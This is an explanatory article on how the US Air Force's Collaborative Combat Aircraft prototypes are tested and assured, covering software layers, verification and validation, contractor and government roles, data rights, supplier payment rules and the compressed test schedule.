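# Testing and assurance of autonomous combat aircraft built with contractors on short schedules

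## The aircraft, the organisations and the usual order of tests

A collaborative combat aircraft is an uncrewed jet that flies beside a crewed fighter, carries sensors or weapons, and takes instructions from a human, usually the fighter's pilot. Officers and journalists often call it a "loyal wingman". The best documented effort to build one is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. Its first batch, Increment 1, has two designs. General Atomics, a long-established maker of military drones, built the YFQ-42A, and Anduril, a defence company founded in 2017, built the YFQ-44A. The Y marks a prototype, so the production aircraft are the FQ-42A and the FQ-44A. The Air Force named them Vengeance and Fury in September 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*).

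The argument for such aircraft is mostly about fleet size and cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), the Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because of cost, and former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall estimated that a CCA would cost about one-third as much as a crewed fighter. He planned on 1,000 CCAs, two for each of 500 advanced fighters. Their possible jobs include air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare and reconnaissance. Military Times describes the aircraft as extending the crewed fighter's sensors and weapons while taking on risks its pilot would otherwise face.

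Air Force officials also expect crews to train on CCAs virtually, which would reduce wear on the airframes. But few faults will show up in peacetime if the aircraft fly little, so testers have to find more of them.

### What the pilot decides and what the software decides

The Air Force calls these aircraft "semi-autonomous", and a flight in October 2026 illustrates the term. The pilot of an F-22 fighter sent broad instructions to one YFQ-44A, and software aboard the YFQ-44A turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks as it flew, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, also reported the description of the pilot as a "quarterback". Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres,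 the tasks or any details of the software. The flight is therefore evidence that a pilot and software can divide the work this way, but it provides hardly any evidence of how well they do so.

For example, a pilot might mark an area on a tablet and order the aircraft to search it for hostile jets. Once the pilot has chosen the task, place and time, the software selects a route, height and speed, points the radar, keeps clear of other aircraft and turns for home when fuel runs low.

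The division between human and software decisions matters most for weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCA will not employ weapons autonomously and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the service's critical weapon programmes, says that the aircraft can run the weapon employment sequence autonomously within parameters that the pilot defines. These statements are compatible because the human decides on the release and the software carries out the steps. But the wider the parameters are, the less the human has decided, and the announcement gives no figures for them.

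The division is also not fixed. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who heads fighter acquisition for the Air Force, has said pilots new to the aircraft wanted every piece of information and control over every small thing it did, but wanted less as they grew comfortable. *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) reports this as good news, and it may be. It also means testers have to watch the pilots, because pilots can come to trust software more than its record justifies.

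### Two layers of software

The software has two layers, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes in *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying and keeps the aircraft within its limits. Mission autonomy sits above it and turns a human's basic directions into specific manoeuvres and tactics. For example, if the mission layer commands a hard left turn, the flight layer calculates which control surfaces to move, and by how much, given the aircraft's speed and weight.

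Different companies can supply the two layers. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, RTX Collins provided mission autonomy for the prototype YFQ-42A and Shield AI provided it for the prototype YFQ-44A, with a government-owned interface standard (the reference architecture, or A-GRA) between software and aircraft.

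The layers also fail differently. A fault in flight autonomy can destroy the aircraft whatever its mission. In April 2026, for example, a YFQ-42A crashed because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. A fault in mission autonomy may leave the aircraft flying properly but towards the wrong place.

Programmers can write the behaviour in either layer by hand as rules, such as turning away if another aircraft is within a certain distance and getting closer, or they can have a computer learn it. To learn tactics, a neural network (a large set of adjustable numbers that converts sensor readings into commands) usually flies a very large number of simulated engagements, and a training program adjusts the numbers so that commands that led to good results become more likely. Real systems often combine hand-written rules with learned behaviour. The public record does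 not show how much of the CCA's mission autonomy is learned.

Learned behaviour is harder to test, partly because it is harder to read. An engineer can inspect a hand-written rule, see where it switches from one action to another, and test both sides of the switch, but cannot find such a point by reading a network. Testers of ordinary code also check that their tests have exercised every branch of the program. A typical network runs the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test can meet that standard while proving almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

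Testers can therefore only sample the possible encounters. Even if an encounter is described by just ten quantities, such as speeds, heights, angles and fuel, and each can take only ten values, there are ten billion combinations. At one second per simulated run, a single computer would need about 317 years to try them all. Testers of conventional systems avoid this by assuming that the system behaves much the same between two nearby test points as it does at those points. That assumption can fail for a learned system, because a small change in the input sometimes produces a large change in the command.

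A network trained in a simulator may have learned to exploit a quirk that is absent in real flight. To catch this, teams fly the software on a stand-in aircraft, an existing type that carries software meant for another, before they risk the new airframe. Retraining a network to fix one fault may also change its behaviour anywhere, so regression testing, the repetition of earlier tests after a change, is a much bigger job than it is for a program in which someone has edited a single rule. One partial remedy is run-time assurance, in which a simple, well-verified monitor overrides the complex software when the aircraft nears a safety limit. The monitor is small enough to test thoroughly, even if the software it overrides is not.

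### Verification, validation, certification, assurance

People in the field use these four words often, and sometimes carelessly. An invented example of a requirement is that the uncrewed aircraft must never come within 500 feet of the fighter it accompanies.

Verification checks whether the aircraft meets the requirement as written. Engineers run thousands of simulated formations, then fly some real ones, and measure the smallest gap between aircraft. If the gap never falls below 500 feet, that is evidence that the aircraft meets the requirement. The simulated runs count only if the simulation has accreditation, a formal finding that it is accurate enough for this use.

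Validation checks whether the requirement was the right one. If fighter pilots break hard towards their wingman under missile attack, and 500 feet leaves no time to react, the aircraft would fail validation even though it passed verification.

Certification is a decision by an authorised official, who examines the evidence and signs a document allowing, for example, a particular aircraft with a particular version of its software to fly in formation no closer than 500 feet. An airworthiness approval is one such decision, in which a technical authority finds that an aircraft can fly safely in a stated configuration and within stated limits.

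Assurance is justified confidence that the separation will hold in service, even with a faulty sensor or a broken data link, and after the next software update. Engineers can set out the grounds for this confidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. They need to revise that argument whenever the facts change, even after a certificate based on it has been issued.

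Official announcements use "verification" and "validation" loosely. In its account of the live-fire test, the U.S. Air Force writes that earlier evaluations "validated" the data link between aircraft and weapon by ensuring that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. Strictly, that is verification, and a reader who takes it for validation will overestimate what the Air Force has shown about performance in combat.

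### Who does what

The same organisations recur throughout any American programme:

- The programme office, a team inside the Air Force, turns the service's needs into a specification, holds the contracts and manages the money and the schedule.
- The contractor designs and builds the aircraft, and does much of the early testing.
- The test wing flies the aircraft for the government. For CCA this is the 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base in California.
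- The airworthiness authority, a senior engineering official who may delegate parts of the job, decides whether the aircraft may fly and within what limits.
- The operational test office is the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who approves plans for combat-realistic tests and reports on the results to Congress.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits weapon programmes on behalf of Congress.
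- Congress grants or refuses the money and writes the laws on testing.

The CCA programme also includes an unusual organisation, the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Its airmen work out how to use the aircraft in combat while engineers are still developing it.

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts at the operational test office, the main independent check in this arrangement. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Remaining staff told the auditors they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know.

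### The usual order for a crewed fighter

A fighter traditionally goes through seven steps, though the details vary between programmes. The table lists the question each step is meant to answer and the person or body whose approval completes it.

| Step | Question | Who signs it off |
|---|---|---|
| Design reviews | Is the design sound and complete enough to build? | Programme manager, on the chief engineer's advice |
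| Ground tests | Do structure, engine and software behave as the design predicts? | Contractor's and programme office's engineers |
| First flight | Can it take off, fly gently and land? | Airworthiness authority for the aircraft, test wing for the test and safety plan |
| Envelope expansion | How fast, how high and how hard can it safely fly? | Airworthiness authority, limit by limit |
| Weapons tests | Does each weapon leave the aircraft cleanly and work? | Weapons-certification and safety officials |
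| Operational tests | Can ordinary crews fight with it? | Operational test office |
| Full-rate production | Should the country buy it in quantity? | Milestone decision authority, the senior official in charge of the programme's major decisions |

The first five steps are mainly developmental testing, in which engineers and test crews look for faults and check the design against its specification. On the ground, engineers bend a test airframe's wings past the highest load expected in flight, shake the structure to find the frequencies at which it vibrates, and run the flight software against simulated sensors. The first flight is deliberately simple, and pilots often leave the landing gear down.

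Test crews then begin the long process of widening the flight envelope, the set of speeds, heights, loads and weights within which the aircraft is cleared to fly. They do this in small steps. Before each new test point, engineers predict what the instruments will record, such as how quickly a vibration in the wing will die away. The pilot flies the point, and the crew moves on only if the measurements match the prediction. A few hundred or a few thousand flights can clear the whole envelope because the physics between neighbouring points is mostly smooth and well understood. Testers cannot simply copy this method for learned software, because they cannot assume that its behaviour between tested points is similarly predictable.

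Weapons tests also build up gradually, from carrying a dummy weapon to releasing it and then to a live shot. Both CCA prototypes have reached the last stage. The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target. The YFQ-42A launched one from its internal bay, according to a December report (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

Operational testing then puts the aircraft in realistic conditions with ordinary service crews. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars operational testing of a major programme until the Director has approved the plan in writing. The contractor's employees may not help to conduct the test, except in support jobs they would also do in combat. An assessment based only on computer models or simulation does not count as operational testing. The Director must then report on whether the testing was adequate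 and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees in Congress have that report. A related provision sets a similar condition for realistic tests of survivability and lethality.

Even this order involves some concurrency, which means starting production before testing is finished. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that the Pentagon has traditionally run its initial operational tests on aircraft from the first small production batches. The law also provides for cases where the Pentagon sends a system into service before the final production decision. The Director must then report as soon as practicable, so troops may have the weapon before Congress receives the report.

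The CCA programme runs much of this in parallel. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025) lists developmental testing led by the contractors, independent evaluations by the 412th Test Wing and operational assessments by the Experimental Operations Unit as parts of one campaign. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that the unit's airmen prepared and flew every sortie in an exercise with the YFQ-44A, with no engineer or test pilot at the controls. Under the traditional order, crews like these would do most of their flying near the end of testing.

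A faster route is appealing because major American programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO contrasts the usual linear method, which fixes requirements at the start and develops hardware and software separately through sequential milestones, with the repeated cycles of design and testing that leading companies use. Its 2025 report on testing largely attributes delays to plans that were too optimistic from the start, though programme offices often blame the problems that tests expose. GAO wants testers involved from the time a programme office draws up its acquisition strategy. The Pentagon accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, accepted five in part and rejected one.

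## Dividing the work and the data between government and contractor

Testing one CCA involves an airframe company, a software company and several government organisations, which want different things from the results. The programme office therefore has to settle who runs each test, who owns the data and who may stop the work before flying starts. If it leaves something out of the contract, it has to negotiate it later, when the contractor usually has more bargaining power.

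During a flight, the test conductor or the range safety officer can end a manoeuvre or send the aircraft home within seconds. The airworthiness authority can ground the type by withdrawing its approval, and a contracting officer can order the company to stop work. Only senior Pentagon officials or Congress can end the whole programme. All of them depend on data that the contractor often sees first. An engineer can stop a flight because of a growing vibration only if the data arrives live, rather than in a summary two weeks later.

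### Contracts for the prototypes and the production aircraft

The Air Force bought the prototypes in stages. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Selected to Build CCA for AFLCMC* (2024) describes a six-month first phase that ended in a preliminary design review, which checks that the basic design is sound enough to develop in detail. The Air Force then exercised an option in the existing contract to pay for detailed design, construction and flight tests. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards* calls the resulting aircraft "production representative", meaning close enough to the production version for test results to apply to both. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026), the money also covered software integration and flights with inert AIM-120 missiles.

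The rules governing these contracts are less clear. HigherGov's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a summary of the programme's budget entry, says that contract details are unavailable at that level of classification. The Pentagon often buys prototypes through an "other transaction agreement", which does not use the standard federal contract terms. Contracting officials write the terms themselves. GAO says this flexibility can attract new companies but warns that it can also reduce oversight of contractors' costs. It also affects testing, because a standard contract includes default clauses on inspection and data, while under a customised agreement the government may get only the access it negotiates. The Marine Corps planned three such agreements for its own CCA prototypes, according to HigherGov.

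The Pentagon also lacks a systematic way to track the standard production contracts that grow out of these agreements. GAO recommended creating one after reviewing 18 weapon systems that had used the agreements, and the Pentagon agreed.

In June 2026, the Air Force awarded both companies new contracts for production and for engineering and manufacturing development, the stage in which a company finishes the design and prepares to build in quantity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the Air Force invited all five original bidders to compete again and that the contracts cover the first three production lots. Colonel Helfrich said each aircraft would cost less than about $30 million, but the exact figure is classified. He declined to say how many aircraft each company would build, according to Breaking Defense's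 *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026).

The type of contract affects how much the government learns about a company's work. If the government reimburses the company's costs, it needs to examine them, and its officials learn a lot about the work by doing so. Under a fixed-price contract, the company delivers an agreed product for an agreed sum and has less reason to give officials access to its accounts or laboratories. GAO warned that moving to firm fixed prices for rocket launches would leave the Air Force with "significantly less insight" into performance and costs, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

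Companies also object to fixed prices. In April 2024 Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said the government should pay a "risk premium" where companies have to invent new technology, as with CCA, because many had lost heavily on fixed-price development (*Anduril and General Atomics to Develop New Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). A company losing money on a fixed-price contract also has a reason to cut tests that the contract does not require.

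The Air Force's June announcement did not give the pricing terms. Outside auditors have not reported them either, since CCA is not among the 12 Air Force programmes that GAO examines individually in its 2026 annual assessment.

### Who runs the flights

The contractors led the first developmental tests. Air Force photo captions place both prototypes at "a California test location" without naming the airfield or its owner. A company that flies from its own airfield controls the runway, the hangar, the control room and the schedule, so it can find a fault in the morning, change the software and fly again without waiting behind other programmes for time on a government range.

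Government engineers can sit in the company's control room, but their usefulness there depends on the powers the contract gives them. They need to see the same displays as the company's engineers, stop a test on their own authority and take away the recordings. On many ordinary military aircraft contracts, a government flight representative also approves the company's flight procedures and crews. An observer with none of these powers will learn something about the aircraft but cannot independently vouch for the result.

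The later handover to government testers seems to have been gradual. When an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight in October 2026, ExecutiveGov listed only government organisations as participants, including the 412th Test Wing, the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron and the 309th Software Engineering Group, part of the Air Force's own software workforce. In November, the YFQ-42A's missile test ran from Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake in California, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

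A handover works only if the contractor delivers its records with the aircraft. The test wing needs to know which parts and software versions flew on each earlier sortie, which faults remain unresolved and what the engineers predicted before each test point. Without those records, it has to repeat the contractor's tests or accept the results unchecked.

### What the buyer needs to receive

Four kinds of material matter most for checking a contractor's claims.

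| Material | What the government cannot do without it | What the contract should require |
|---|---|---|
| Raw telemetry (the measurements an aircraft records or transmits many times a second) | Look for a fault that the contractor's summary left out | Complete recordings, with definitions of every signal, within a set time after each flight |
| Source code (the program as its engineers wrote it) | Inspect the rules, trace a fault or hire someone else to repair it | The code and the tools to build it, with permission to show both to outside reviewers |
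| Training data and the trained network | Find out which situations the network practised, and aim tests at those it did not | Both as named deliverables, along with the training scenarios and settings |
| The simulator | Run its own scenarios, or judge whether the simulation is accurate enough to accredit | A working copy, its supporting data and the right to alter scenarios |

The April crash of the YFQ-42A shows why summaries are not enough. To confirm the autopilot's error, an investigator would compare the weight and balance figures the autopilot was using with the fuel and equipment actually aboard. Knowing from a summary that the autopilot had worked normally until take-off would not help.

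Simulator access matters because companies base large claims on simulations. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026) reports Anduril's claim that "thousands of simulations", together with hundreds of hours of work with Air Force experts, have demonstrated that the FQ-44 will excel in a high-end fight. The claim may be true, but the number of runs is weak evidence for it, because an error in the simulator, such as an enemy missile that turns too slowly, is repeated in every run.

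Under the Pentagon's standard rules, the government's rights to software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all of it, it gets unlimited rights. If both sides paid, the government can usually share the software with other contractors for government work. If the company paid for all of it, the government's rights are much narrower. Collins Aerospace has advertised "nearly a decade of dedicated investment" in its autonomy software, so the government's rights to at least some of that code may be narrow unless it has negotiated for more.

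The standard rules give the government broader rights in test results. If a contract specifies a test as part of the work, the government generally gets unlimited rights in the data from it. The government may get nothing from a test that the company runs for itself outside the contract. The programme office should therefore write the important tests into the contract, even those the company would have run anyway.

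The government can have the right to use data without having the right to receive it. Pentagon contracts normally include a contract data requirements list, which sets out each item the company must deliver and when. If the telemetry is not on that list, broad rights to it may be of little practical use. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found that programme staff do not always plan properly for the data rights they need and that the Pentagon struggles to review fully what it receives. The report mainly concerned repairs, maintenance and modernisation, but for a learned system the problem comes sooner, because testers need the data before the aircraft enters service.

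The F-35 is the usual cautionary example because Lockheed Martin retains substantial intellectual property rights over much of the fighter's software and technical data, according to EurAsian Times (2026). GAO has reviewed sole-source contracts and data rights across several programmes, including the F-35. It found that the Pentagon lacks a comprehensive strategy for such problems, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*.

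### What the reference architecture standardises

To reduce dependence on one supplier, the CCA programme relies mainly on its reference architecture (A-GRA), which standardises what passes between the mission autonomy and the rest of the aircraft. As an invented example, such a standard might require a turn command to contain a heading in degrees, a height in feet and a time, and require the aircraft to report its position and remaining fuel in a fixed format. Any software that follows the standard can then, in principle, work with any aircraft that follows it.

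Because the government owns the standard, no company can charge others for using it or change it to shut out a rival. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* states that all suppliers must comply with the standard continuously. According to Aviation Week, the Air Force, Navy, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command have agreed on a common baseline for autonomy, the architecture and the data link.

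Two aircraft with a common interface can still fly differently. Suppose software orders a level turn at 250 metres per second. An aircraft turning at 4 g has a turning radius of about 1.6 kilometres, while one limited to 2 g needs about 3.7 kilometres. Both can accept the same message and comply with the standard, yet after a quarter-turn they will be more than two kilometres apart. Formation tactics that the supplier developed on the first aircraft could be dangerous on the second. Compliance tests show that two systems can exchange messages, so testers still have to find out whether the combination flies and fights well.

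Owning the interface does not automatically give the government access to the code on either side of it. The government can replace a supplier more easily, but it may still be unable to explain why that supplier's software made a particular turn.

In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that it had validated the architecture across both aircraft and that Collins and Shield AI had started semi-autonomous flight testing. Collins's software, Sidekick, had controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it commands. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* reported that Shield AI's software, Hivemind, had not yet flown on the YFQ-44A and that the company expected to begin "in the coming months". Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* also reported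 that Anduril and Shield AI had not yet flown together.

At the time of the announcement, the flight evidence covered one supplier's software on one type of aircraft. It showed that one company's software could work with another company's aircraft for hours, but not that the Air Force can swap suppliers. Two aircraft and two software products make four possible pairings, and the Air Force had integrated two and flown one. A direct test would put both products on the same aircraft, perhaps switching between them in flight.

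The flight also provides little evidence of how well the aircraft performs. General Atomics reported that the aircraft carried out commands "with high accuracy", but the published accounts do not include error measurements or a list of the commands. In service, a fighter pilot would direct the aircraft, but none did on this flight.

### The software competition and its payment rule

The Air Force kept the software competition mostly secret for years. Defense Daily's *CCA Autonomy Contracts Awarded to Five Vendors* reported in July 2024 that five companies had won classified contracts, but officials did not confirm Collins and Shield AI as the prototype suppliers until February 2026.

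In June 2026 the Air Force put Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins and Shield AI in a six-year contract pool, from which it can order software licences at any time. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received money for the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to keep one or two of these three for the second round and to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. By then the software has to meet the Air Force's criteria for an initial operational capability, the first version fit for use by a combat unit. Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* quoted Helfrich, by then a brigadier general, as saying in late September that the choice of companies for the second round was close.

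Keeping the losing companies in the pool lets the Air Force turn to one that already works to the same interface if the chosen software turns out to have a serious fault. Anduril's history suggests that early rankings can change. The company told Breaking Defense that it had found basic problems in its first approach to autonomy and carried out "a complete rebuild". But a backup company needs test time as well as a contract, because software left unused for two years will be a poor substitute for software that has been flying throughout.

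Under a more unusual payment rule, the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the supplier provides a combat capability that matches airmen's needs and feedback. It has not published a formula, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a licence costs $1 million for each of 150 aircraft, and 30% of the fee is paid in proportion to a score between 0 and 1. The supplier is guaranteed $105 million and can earn up to $45 million more. Raising its score from 0.6 to 0.8 earns it another $9 million.

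This is better than paying on delivery because a supplier loses money if its software meets every written requirement but pilots cannot use it. The supplier therefore has a reason to listen to pilots and keep improving the product after winning the contract. In the terms of the previous section, the rule rewards validation as well as verification.

However, tying the fee to this score also gives more weight to what operators can see than to rare faults. Suppose the software has a dangerous fault that appears once in 1,000 sorties, and the Air Force bases the score on 50 sorties. The fault has about a 5% chance of appearing in those 50. If it would cut the score by 0.3, or $13.5 million, removing it beforehand is worth only about $660,000 in expected fees. Making the pilot's display easier to use might earn the full $9 million. Yet if 150 aircraft each flew 50 sorties a year, the fault would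 appear about seven or eight times a year.

The rule could also distort the tests. A supplier that knows the scoring scenarios can tune its software to them, and one that fears a low score may argue for gentler conditions or keep quiet about a weakness. Operators may give higher marks to software that requires little effort from them, including software they trust too much. Because there is ordinarily no combat in which to measure "combat performance", it will have to be measured in exercises and simulations, so the choice of exercise will affect how much the supplier is paid. The government also has an incentive to give low scores, because they save it money.

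The Air Force could limit these effects by keeping some scenarios secret, paying suppliers to report their own faults, and making the safety findings a condition of any payment instead of one part of the score. It has not said whether it does any of this. The fee may be the smaller incentive in the first year, because the company that becomes the primary supplier stands to gain much more than a few points on the score would earn it.

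### Should contractors test their own aircraft?

Speed is the main reason to let contractors run early tests. General Atomics went from contract award to first flight in 15 months, and the YFQ-42A returned to flight with a software fix about six weeks after its crash. The engineers who designed an aircraft are usually the quickest to work out what went wrong with it. To run every early test itself, the government would need to duplicate much of their knowledge, and it has been losing test staff. A company also wants to find faults early because those found in service cost more to repair and can destroy its reputation.

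The objection is that the company wants to sell the aircraft, and its engineers can favour a result without falsifying anything. They can choose calm weather, repeat a failed run until it works, stop before the hardest condition or define success after seeing the data, and someone who reads only the final report may not notice. Competition encourages a company to work harder on its product, but also to present its results well. In November 2026, during the first round of the software competition, Shield AI announced that Hivemind had achieved "two firsts" in three weeks, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would give only limited details of December's Emerald Flag exercise, in which both aircraft were due to take part, and would not discuss its test plans. Outsiders therefore get much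 of their information about the software from companies competing to sell it.

Anduril's position is particularly awkward because it builds the FQ-44 and competes to supply mission autonomy, while its rival Shield AI has been developing software for the same aircraft. Shield AI depends on Anduril for some of its integration work and probably for flight time, and Anduril's engineers may see how its software performs. There is no public evidence that Anduril has abused this position. Still, the contract should give the government control of the flight schedule and require that the engineers who support Shield AI be separate from those who write Anduril's own software.

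Helfrich said that the YFQ-42A crash played no part in the choice of production contractors. Keeping a crash out of that decision could encourage honest testing, since a company that expects to lose a contract after one crash will avoid the flights most likely to expose faults. But it is unclear how much the Air Force weighed reliability when it awarded the contracts. The published criteria were schedule, cost and performance.

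The conflict of interest matters less where a failure is hard to hide. If an autopilot loses control, everybody in the control room can see it, and the company has a strong reason to fix it quickly. Mission autonomy needs more caution, because somebody has to judge whether a tactic was good, and a poor one can look fine against an easy opponent. A sensible division would let contractors lead the early flying, give government testers all the raw data and control over some of the test conditions, and have independent evaluators judge combat performance.

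## Deciding which steps to shorten, overlap or postpone

Once the contract settles who runs each test, the programme office has to fit the tests into two or three years instead of ten or more. It can do a step faster, run it alongside another step, postpone it until after the decision it should inform, or drop it. Each option brings the finish date forward but creates different risks.

Some steps can be shortened with almost no added risk, for example when a company flies from its own airfield instead of waiting for a government range. Starting from an existing design also saves time. Aviation Week reports that the YFQ-42A draws heavily on the XQ-67A, an earlier General Atomics drone that served as its flying prototype, so some of the work was done before the 15 months from contract award to first flight. Shortening the schedule becomes risky when engineers have less time to study one flight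 before the next. Odd readings then go uninvestigated, and sometimes there is an accident whose warning signs were already in the data. Companies sometimes let the date slip instead. Anduril expected to fly the YFQ-44A in September 2025 and then in early October, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but flew it later that month.

Running steps in parallel can save more time, but one team then has to start work before another team's results are ready. Suppose a factory starts making wings while engineers are still bending a test wing to find its breaking point. If the test shows that a rib has to be thicker, the tooling, stocked parts and finished wings are all wrong. This can lead to scrapped parts, refits and a fleet of slightly different aircraft that testers may have to clear separately. Overlap can also expose problems early. Anduril told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it had spent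 two years refining its production system alongside the aircraft. It used full-rate tooling on the prototypes, so it could find manufacturing faults while it was building only a few aircraft.

Postponing a test leaves the decision-maker with less information. By the time the test takes place, a factory, its suppliers and a squadron may depend on a good result. If the result is bad, new aircraft go into storage, the squadron flies them under temporary restrictions, or officials sign waivers.

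Dropping a test is reasonable when the aircraft no longer has the system it checks. An uncrewed jet, for example, has no ejection seat or oxygen supply. If a test is dropped for any other reason, any fault it would have found will first appear in service, possibly in combat, and until then nobody can say how likely that fault is.

A postponed test may also never be run, even if no one decides to drop it. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the operational test office's fiscal 2025 review of the fighter, records that testers carried out only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests, mainly because the team had lost staff, and moved the rest to 2026. A postponed test is less likely to be dropped if it has a date, a budget and a team, and if a later decision cannot go ahead without it.

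### The Increment 1 calendar

The Air Force awarded the prototype contracts on 24 April 2024, according to *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. At the time, it planned to decide on production in fiscal 2026 and field the aircraft before the end of the decade, according to the Congressional Research Service. ExecutiveGov's *Air Force CCA Increment 1 program* reports that both designs had passed their critical design reviews, the last major check before building, by the end of 2024. Anduril's ground tests began in April 2025, according to AVweb.

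The table separates what the Air Force knew when it awarded the production contracts on 17 June 2026 from what it learned afterwards.

| Step and date | Evidence on 17 June 2026 | Evidence that came later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype awards, April 2024, and design reviews, by the end of 2024 | Two reviewed designs, chosen from five | Tests of whatever changed between the prototypes and the production aircraft | CSIS, ExecutiveGov |
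| Ground tests, from April 2025 | Work on engines, avionics, autonomy and ground control | Trials of portable control stations, August 2026 | AVweb, U.S. Air Force |
| YFQ-42A first flight, August 2025 | About ten months of flying, with a six-week break after a crash | More flying with the corrected software | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| YFQ-44A first flight, October 2025 | About eight months of flying | More flying, including a live firing in July 2026 | AVweb, U.S. Air Force |
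| Mission software in flight, from February 2026 | Collins's software on the YFQ-42A, and reportedly Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A | Results of the three-company competition | U.S. Air Force, DefenseScoop |
| Inert missile carriage, from February 2026 | YFQ-44A flights with inert AIM-120s | Live firings | U.S. Air Force, DefenseScoop |
| Exercise by the Experimental Operations Unit, April 2026 | Airmen prepared and flew the YFQ-44A | Emerald Flag exercise, planned for December 2026 | U.S. Air Force, Singsit |
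| YFQ-44A live firing, July 2026 | None | One AIM-120 at a digital target | U.S. Air Force |
| YFQ-42A live firing, November 2026 | None | One AIM-120 from the internal bay | Singsit |
| Choice of main software supplier, due by summer 2027 | Three products still working towards the criteria for a first combat-ready version | An assessment after each six-month round | DefenseScoop |

The YFQ-42A also carried inert missiles on flights in 2026. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes an Air Force release that dates those flights only to "earlier this year", so they may have come before or after the production decision.

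Helfrich argued that awarding the contracts four months early showed that both aircraft were mature enough. The evidence supports this fairly well for the basic airframes, which had flown for months. It is much weaker for combat, since neither aircraft had fired a missile and the Air Force had not chosen the software that would direct the aircraft. TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production* described the programme as "still deep in the developmental phase". Helfrich also told Aviation Week that the production designs had "evolved", though they were fundamentally the same aircraft. Prototype results therefore apply only to the parts that stayed the same.

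If the Air Force had waited the four months, it would have seen the first missile firing and the control-station trials before deciding. It might not have lost much by waiting, because it could not award the first production lot until Congress passed the fiscal 2027 budget. At the end of November, General Atomics was still building aircraft with its own money while the government's funding plans continued to "mature", according to its *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026). But the early award probably helped the companies hire staff and order parts.

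This arrangement makes the overlap less risky for the government than the June announcement suggests. If a test exposes a fault before the government buys the aircraft, the government still has some power to make the company pay for the repair. But the company has put its own money into aircraft that a bad test result could make unsaleable, so it has another reason to want a good one.

The same General Atomics release calls the June award "EMD-Lite and Production", which implies a reduced version of engineering and manufacturing development (EMD). Neither this release nor the Air Force's announcement lists what the companies may leave out. The Air Force described the aircraft as ready for "full-scale manufacturing", which is not the legal term "full-rate production". It did not say how many it would buy before the operational test office reports.

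### The argument for accepting test risk

In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Helfrich said the response to the YFQ-42A crash had validated the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", which let the programme move faster towards fielding. He said the programme was set up to learn, even by "failing forward".

Test risk here means lost prototypes, failed tests and money spent on work that has to be redone. Operational risk falls on the crews, who may go to war without the aircraft because it is late, or with one that does not work. Flying prototypes hard reduces both operational risks because it exposes faults sooner. Ordering production aircraft before testing is finished reduces the risk of delay but can increase the risk that the aircraft do not work.

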